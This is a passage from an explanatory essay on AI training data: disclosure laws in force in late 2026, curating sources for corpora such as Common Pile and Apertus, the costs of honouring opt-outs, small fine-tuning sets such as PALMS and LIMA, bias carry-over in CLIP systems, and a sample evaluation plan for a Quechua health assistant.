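Even so, outsiders could check LAION-400M, LAION-5B and CommonPool only because their makers had published them. LAION argues that open datasets are safer for this reason. Closed datasets aren't necessarily cleaner, even though the known scandals are mostly about open ones. Companies that crawl the same web are likely to collect some of the same material, and Amazon's scan suggests they do. A buyer who rejects a model trained on LAION-5B because of the dataset's record, and chooses one with secret training data, could be taking the same risk without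 knowing it.

Open release also causes harm, since nobody can recall a dataset that people have downloaded. Hong and colleagues recognise that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose less. One compromise is to give access only to researchers who identify themselves. LAION now requires people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This keeps outside audits possible and gives LAION some record of who has the data. But it doesn't stop an approved user from passing on a copy, and an organisation that controls access could turn away its critics.

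### What the law requires in late 2026

Three sets of rules deal directly with training data. The table shows their status at the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and of AI in some regulated products | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with as few errors as possible | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |
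| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models such as GPT or Gemini | Publish a summary of the training content | Has applied since August 2025; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics | Has applied since January 2026; under challenge in court |

The high-risk rules go furthest because they cover the quality of the data as well as its description. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. Providers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law, but by October only one had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock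 and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the delay postpones this problem without fixing it.

The high-risk rules also fit a small dataset better than a web crawl. A company that builds a hiring tool can say whom the tool will assess and compare those people with the people in its data. The developer of a general model doesn't know every use in advance, so it has no single population to represent. For general models, the Act relies on the public summary instead.

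California's law is more specific about what a summary must cover. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, any cleaning, and whether the data contains personal information. Developers may give ranges and estimates. The law covers systems released since January 2022, with no general exemption for small companies or open models. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through consumer-protection law.

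In practice the summaries can be very general. For CommonPool, a simple "yes" would have truthfully answered the question about personal information. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator can't tell from it whether a model learned from her drawings, and an auditor can't estimate how many résumés the data contains.

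xAI (now SpaceXAI), which develops the chatbot Grok, is challenging even this much disclosure in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. The state answers that the summaries are factual product information, like other disclosures companies have to make. A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for the company could undermine other transparency laws.

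AI researchers and two advocacy groups have asked the court to uphold the law. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises their argument that secret training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and copies of the tests developers use to measure their models. That is a good reason for outside scrutiny, but a high-level summary would reveal few of these problems; Thiel, for example, needed the links to find the abuse images in LAION-5B.

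Privacy law can also apply, but its coverage varies by jurisdiction. Hong and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection law covers personal data even when it is already public, while the privacy laws of California and Oregon exclude much publicly available information. A résumé on an open website could therefore have more protection if its owner lives in Germany rather than California. In either place, people can ask for deletion only if they find out that a dataset includes them.

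None of the three rules on training data requires a developer to let outsiders examine the data or to publish the results of a random sample. A sampling rule would be fairly easy to follow, since reading 10,000 items takes the same amount of work for any corpus. The developer would state what its readers looked for, how many cases they confirmed and how many more there could be. It wouldn't have to name any sources, which would avoid much of xAI's objection about trade secrets. A sample would be no use for material as rare as the abuse images in LAION-5B, so the developer would instead have to report which lists and search methods it had used.

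## Using both: chosen sources at large scale and small sets in later training

A team can choose its sources one by one and still gather terabytes of text, because people can read a list of sources even when the corpus itself is too large to read. It can also pretrain a model on a broad crawl and use its hand-checked data in later stages, when a few thousand examples can change how the model behaves.

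### Choosing sources instead of documents

BigScience, an open research project with more than a thousand participants, began building a corpus from chosen sources in 2021. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers catalogued 252 sources in languages they knew and suggested another 456 websites. The finished corpus has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% came from sources people chose. The rest came from OSCAR, a corpus made from Common Crawl, and native speakers helped to filter the OSCAR text. BigScience used ROOTS to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

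Even with this much participation, languages that linguists group under Africa supplied only 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 1,322 from the languages of Eurasia, a group that includes English, French and Arabic. Even speakers who know the best sources in their language can't pick text that nobody has written down or put online.

In a more recent project, *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 7.6 terabytes of mainly English text from 30 sources. They accepted only text that is out of copyright or that its owners allow anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. They left out some large collections whose licence labels they didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant.

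A program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for web pages with Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may cover only one picture on a page, so people checked the thousand largest sites and kept those whose license covered all their content. The team also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and used software to transcribe 470,000 hours of speech from them. The manual work was feasible because people checked a few thousand sites and channels rather than every document.

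To test the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues filtered it, gave more weight to the better sources, and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, then compared it with identical models trained on other datasets. It beat the models trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test, but a model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered web corpus without licence limits, did better on most tests. The model trained on licensed text had the best results on two tests of academic knowledge and clearly worse results on three tests of everyday common sense.

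The team then trained two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests. But those competing models date from 2023, and Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. The Common Pile is too small for training runs of that length. The team already had to include some sources six times to reach one trillion tokens, and up to 16 times to reach two trillion.

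### Who is missing from licensed text

Much of the Common Pile comes from institutions, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates and government regulations. It also contains old books. Kandpal and colleagues note that personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented, which may explain the low scores on tests of common sense. They also removed non-English text before training.

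Books published before 1929 reflect the attitudes of their time, and court records often describe poor people and minorities in the words of officials. A corpus chosen for legal safety could therefore contain more old stereotypes than a recent crawl. The team tested its models on knowledge, reasoning and code, so the results don't show whether it does.

An open licence is also only limited evidence of consent. Someone who chose one in 2010 agreed to reuse in general but had probably never considered language models. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this.

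### What honouring opt-outs costs

A looser rule keeps far more text. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages, and many have used it to block AI companies since 2023. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied these requests retroactively when they trained a family of open models in Switzerland. They collected the files from January 2025 and removed blocked content from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages, leaving enough text to train on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them not in English.

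Opt-outs protect fewer people than licences do. If Hernández-Cano and colleagues couldn't find a site's opt-out file, they treated that as permission to use the site. Only the site's owner controls the file, so someone who posts on a large platform can't opt out separately. Copies of blocked articles also remain on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) looked for documents that shared a long passage with a New York Times article. Removing blocked sites reduced these documents' share of the corpus by only a quarter.

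Fan and colleagues also measured the effect on performance by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with or without the blocked sites. Average accuracy on ten general tests was 42.8% without the sites and 42.5% with them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, accuracy stayed about the same, at 42.6%, probably because other sites repeat the same facts.

Medicine was an exception. The team trained a model on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, then added blocked medical sites to the last 100 billion tokens of training. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of public health and science. These are single training runs, but adding blocked news or science sites instead had smaller effects on both tests. A team building a health assistant may therefore need to negotiate with medical publishers.

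The Apertus models themselves allow a less controlled comparison with models from 2024 whose developers did not publish their training data. The table gives average accuracy before chatbot training.

| Model | General language tests | Factual and regional knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% |
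| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% |

The small Apertus model did slightly better than its Llama counterpart, but the large one did much worse on knowledge. Opt-outs are unlikely to explain a gap that appears at only one size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) too low for the large model.

Covering many languages didn't guarantee knowledge of the places where people speak them. The Apertus data includes 1,811 languages, yet on questions about regional knowledge in 45 less commonly tested languages, the two smaller models tied and the larger Llama model led by five points. The way the team cut the data probably didn't help. It kept the best third of the text in the 20 languages with the most data, then cut every other language to a random third, and later to a random tenth, to preserve the proportions found on the web.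 A team that wanted to serve speakers of rare languages would have kept all their text and repeated it. The team also didn't filter the rare languages for toxicity, which left their speakers with less protection from abusive text.

### What each training stage can change

Developers can use different data at each stage of training a model. The table shows how Hernández-Cano and colleagues did this for the larger Apertus model.

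| Stage | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Broad web text, code and some mathematics | 12 trillion tokens |
| Late pretraining | More strictly filtered text, with Wikipedia and translations at the end | 3 trillion tokens |
| Instruction training | Questions and requests with example answers | 4.2 million examples |
| Preference training | Better and worse answers to the same prompts | 453,000 prompts |

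Early pretraining supplies most of a model's languages, facts and associations, and late pretraining changes their emphasis. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, researchers replaced 30% of the last 100 billion tokens with educational English pages. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.2% in English and from 44.3% to 44.6% on the multilingual tests.

Small curated datasets usually enter during instruction training and preference training. Instruction training teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and preference training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Apertus learned from about 46,000 examples in Romansh (a Swiss language with some 60,000 speakers), 7,339 in African languages, and 226 about a charter of values written for the project.

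When Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed instruction data with restrictive or unclear licences, the mean of 13 published scores fell from 46.6% to 43.5%. Two versions of one test, MMLU, account for the whole drop, and the other 11 scores averaged about the same as before. A developer might therefore lose little by using only instruction data with clear, permissive licences, except on exam questions like those in MMLU.

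The charter is a short document that influenced a large dataset. It has 11 principles, such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. For 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects, another company's model, Qwen3-32B, scored possible answers by how well they followed the charter, and Apertus then learned to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, 97% of those with an opinion agreed with the principles on average. But people who agree with a principle may still disagree with how Qwen applies it. Even deciding which prompts were controversial was difficult, since human validators were unanimous on only 52% of the items they labelled.

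### From 80 examples to 1,000

The idea that a tiny dataset could correct a large model goes back to OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). The researchers chose the values they wanted GPT-3 to express on subjects such as injustice and mental health, then wrote 80 questions with answers that reflected those values. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on this set and, for comparison, fine-tuned others on an equally small set of well-written answers about neutral subjects.

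The models trained on the 80 examples produced less toxic text than the comparison models, and human raters judged their answers closer to the chosen values. The effect was stronger in larger models, and general ability hardly changed. But the researchers added examples wherever early versions did badly, so the evaluations partly shaped the training data. A new set of questions written by people outside the project would have been a harder test.

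Eighty examples also give a few people a great deal of influence. Under one set of instructions, writers had to make answers "encyclopedic", with no first person, personal experience or feelings. That rules out much of what people might want to say about discrimination they have experienced. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) points out that the target values came from American and international human rights law, and that the process depends heavily on the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators. It also says the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, even though the dataset is small.

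In 2023, researchers led by Meta created LIMA by fine-tuning a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 750 from online forums and guides and 250 written by hand. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion in pretraining. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later examples mostly teach it which style and format to use.

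If this conclusion is right, a small team can change how a model addresses people at little cost. But it is also a reason not to rely on a small set to help a group that was missing from pretraining, because the model would have almost no knowledge of that group for the later examples to draw on.

### Whether later training removes earlier bias

The most hopeful evidence for late curation concerns CLIP. Developers often connect a CLIP model to a language model to build a system that can describe pictures and answer questions about them. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether the CLIP model's biases carry over to the combined system. They chose ten CLIP models with similar general performance but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model. They trained only a small connector between the two models, using the same data each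 time.

They then compared bias before and after adaptation in 28 ways, covering different measures, tasks and groups, and found no statistically significant correlations. The ten models had also become more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.940 for the original CLIP models to 0.994 after adaptation, where 1 means that two models represent the same similarities between pictures. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the bias a CLIP model starts with becomes "largely irrelevant" once it has adapted to the language model.

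That conclusion is too strong for ten models. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the largest was 0.61, so the test could easily miss a moderate link between early and later bias. Also, if the models do converge, they may all end up with the same bias, which could come from the shared language model or the connector's training data. The experiment gives a developer some reason to doubt that swapping one CLIP model for a less biased one will make the finished system fairer, but it is not evidence that the finished system is fair.

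Other research suggests when bias from pretraining carries over to the final model. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, in which the bias of a pretrained vision model affected the final model only if the later training data was scarce or also biased. They also cite a study of text models by Steed and colleagues (2022), in which bias in the later data mattered more than bias in pretraining. Yet when Steed and colleagues changed the bias of the later data, the change affected only models without any pretraining.

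The balancing experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues help explain the mixed results. Balancing late in training worked better against a general preference for one gender than against links between gender and occupation, so late curation may leave many specific stereotypes in place. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should address human concerns at every stage, not just after pretraining, and these experiments support that argument for stereotypes.

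The condition about scarce data matters most for small groups. A developer can collect millions of examples for later training in English, but perhaps only a few thousand in a language with little text online. For speakers of that language, late curation is then least likely to overwrite what the model learned before.

### Changing what a model says and adding what it knows

Suppose a model describes a festival with an insulting stereotype. If its pretraining data also included accurate accounts of the festival, a few hundred good examples may teach it to use those instead. Otherwise, the same examples may teach it to be polite about the festival and invent the details. The invented description would score better on a toxicity test than the stereotype but could be more misleading, because it sounds respectful and informed.

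A team can tell these cases apart by testing the model on facts that don't appear in the small set. If the model answers correctly, it already had the knowledge and the small set helped it use that knowledge. If it improves only on the facts in the small set, the team has to supply documents, usually through more pretraining, as Fan and colleagues did with the medical sites.

The Romansh results fit this distinction, although they don't prove it. Apertus was trained on Romansh in pretraining and again in its 46,000 instruction examples, and it translated the language better than Llama 3.3 70B. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, the best score for Vallader, one of six written varieties, was 38.6 when translating into German and 12.2 when translating from German. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests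 that the model is much better at interpreting Vallader than at generating it, and answering people in their own language requires both.

### A plan for a health assistant in Puno Quechua

Suppose a health service in southern Peru wants an assistant to answer questions in Puno Quechua about pregnancy, children's fevers and common medicines. Since most speakers can't write the language, the assistant has to understand and produce speech. The thresholds in the plan below are illustrative, and health workers and speakers should set the real ones.

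| Stage | Data | Check before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | An existing open model with good Spanish and published training data | Count the Quechua documents and have speakers read a sample |
| More pretraining | Permitted Spanish medical text, every usable Quechua text and some general text | Test understanding of unseen Quechua, and make sure that Spanish has not got worse |
| Instruction training | 2,000 questions from speakers, with answers by health workers and translators | Test on questions about facts outside the set |
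| Speech recognition | The existing 66 hours of recordings, plus new ones from older people and remote districts | Measure word errors by group, especially for symptoms, numbers and "not" |

The second stage is necessary because the model can't learn medicine from the Quechua data. The 36 hours of checked transcripts hold about 216,000 words at 100 words a minute, roughly the length of two novels. The model has to learn medicine mainly from Spanish and apply that knowledge in Quechua. For facts that must be exact, such as doses, the assistant should look up a document that clinicians have approved instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

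The two kinds of data need different audits. A speaker could read all 216,000 words carefully in a week and remove insults, errors and text in other languages. The project should also ask the people who made the recordings whether they accept this new use. The Spanish medical text will be too large to read in full, so clinicians would check a random sample of a few thousand documents for dangerous advice and log what each filter removed. The 2,000 written answers can also train a filter that finds more useful Spanish pages, which is how Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using small, good datasets.

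The main measure should be worst-group accuracy, counting an answer as right only if clinicians judge it correct and safe and speakers judge it clear. The project would test the assistant on 1,200 spoken questions from people who contributed no training data, then compare scores by sex, age group and district. For a group with 400 questions and a score near 90%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The project would then ask the same questions in Spanish, because giving Quechua speakers worse advice than Spanish speakers is unfair even if the Quechua score looks respectable.

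The plan fails if any group scores below 90%, if Quechua scores more than five points below Spanish, or if clinicians find any answer that could seriously hurt someone. Even if they found none among 1,200 answers, the true rate could still be one in 400. At 10,000 questions a month, that could mean 25 dangerous answers a month, so clinicians would have to keep checking samples after the launch.

To find the cause of a failure, the project should also test versions of the model that skipped the second stage, the third or both. If the 2,000 answers made the assistant sound better but no more accurate on new questions, the money should go to documents rather than more examples. If the assistant answers correctly when a person types the question but not when someone speaks it, the problem is speech recognition. This is a real risk here because the existing speech model did much worse on radio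 and social media than on speech like its training data.

The project should also compare the assistant with a simpler option, a telephone line that plays recorded answers. By the third stage, the project will have 2,000 answers that health workers have approved, and speakers could record them. If the assistant isn't clearly more useful than the recordings and at least as safe, the health service should launch the telephone line instead.
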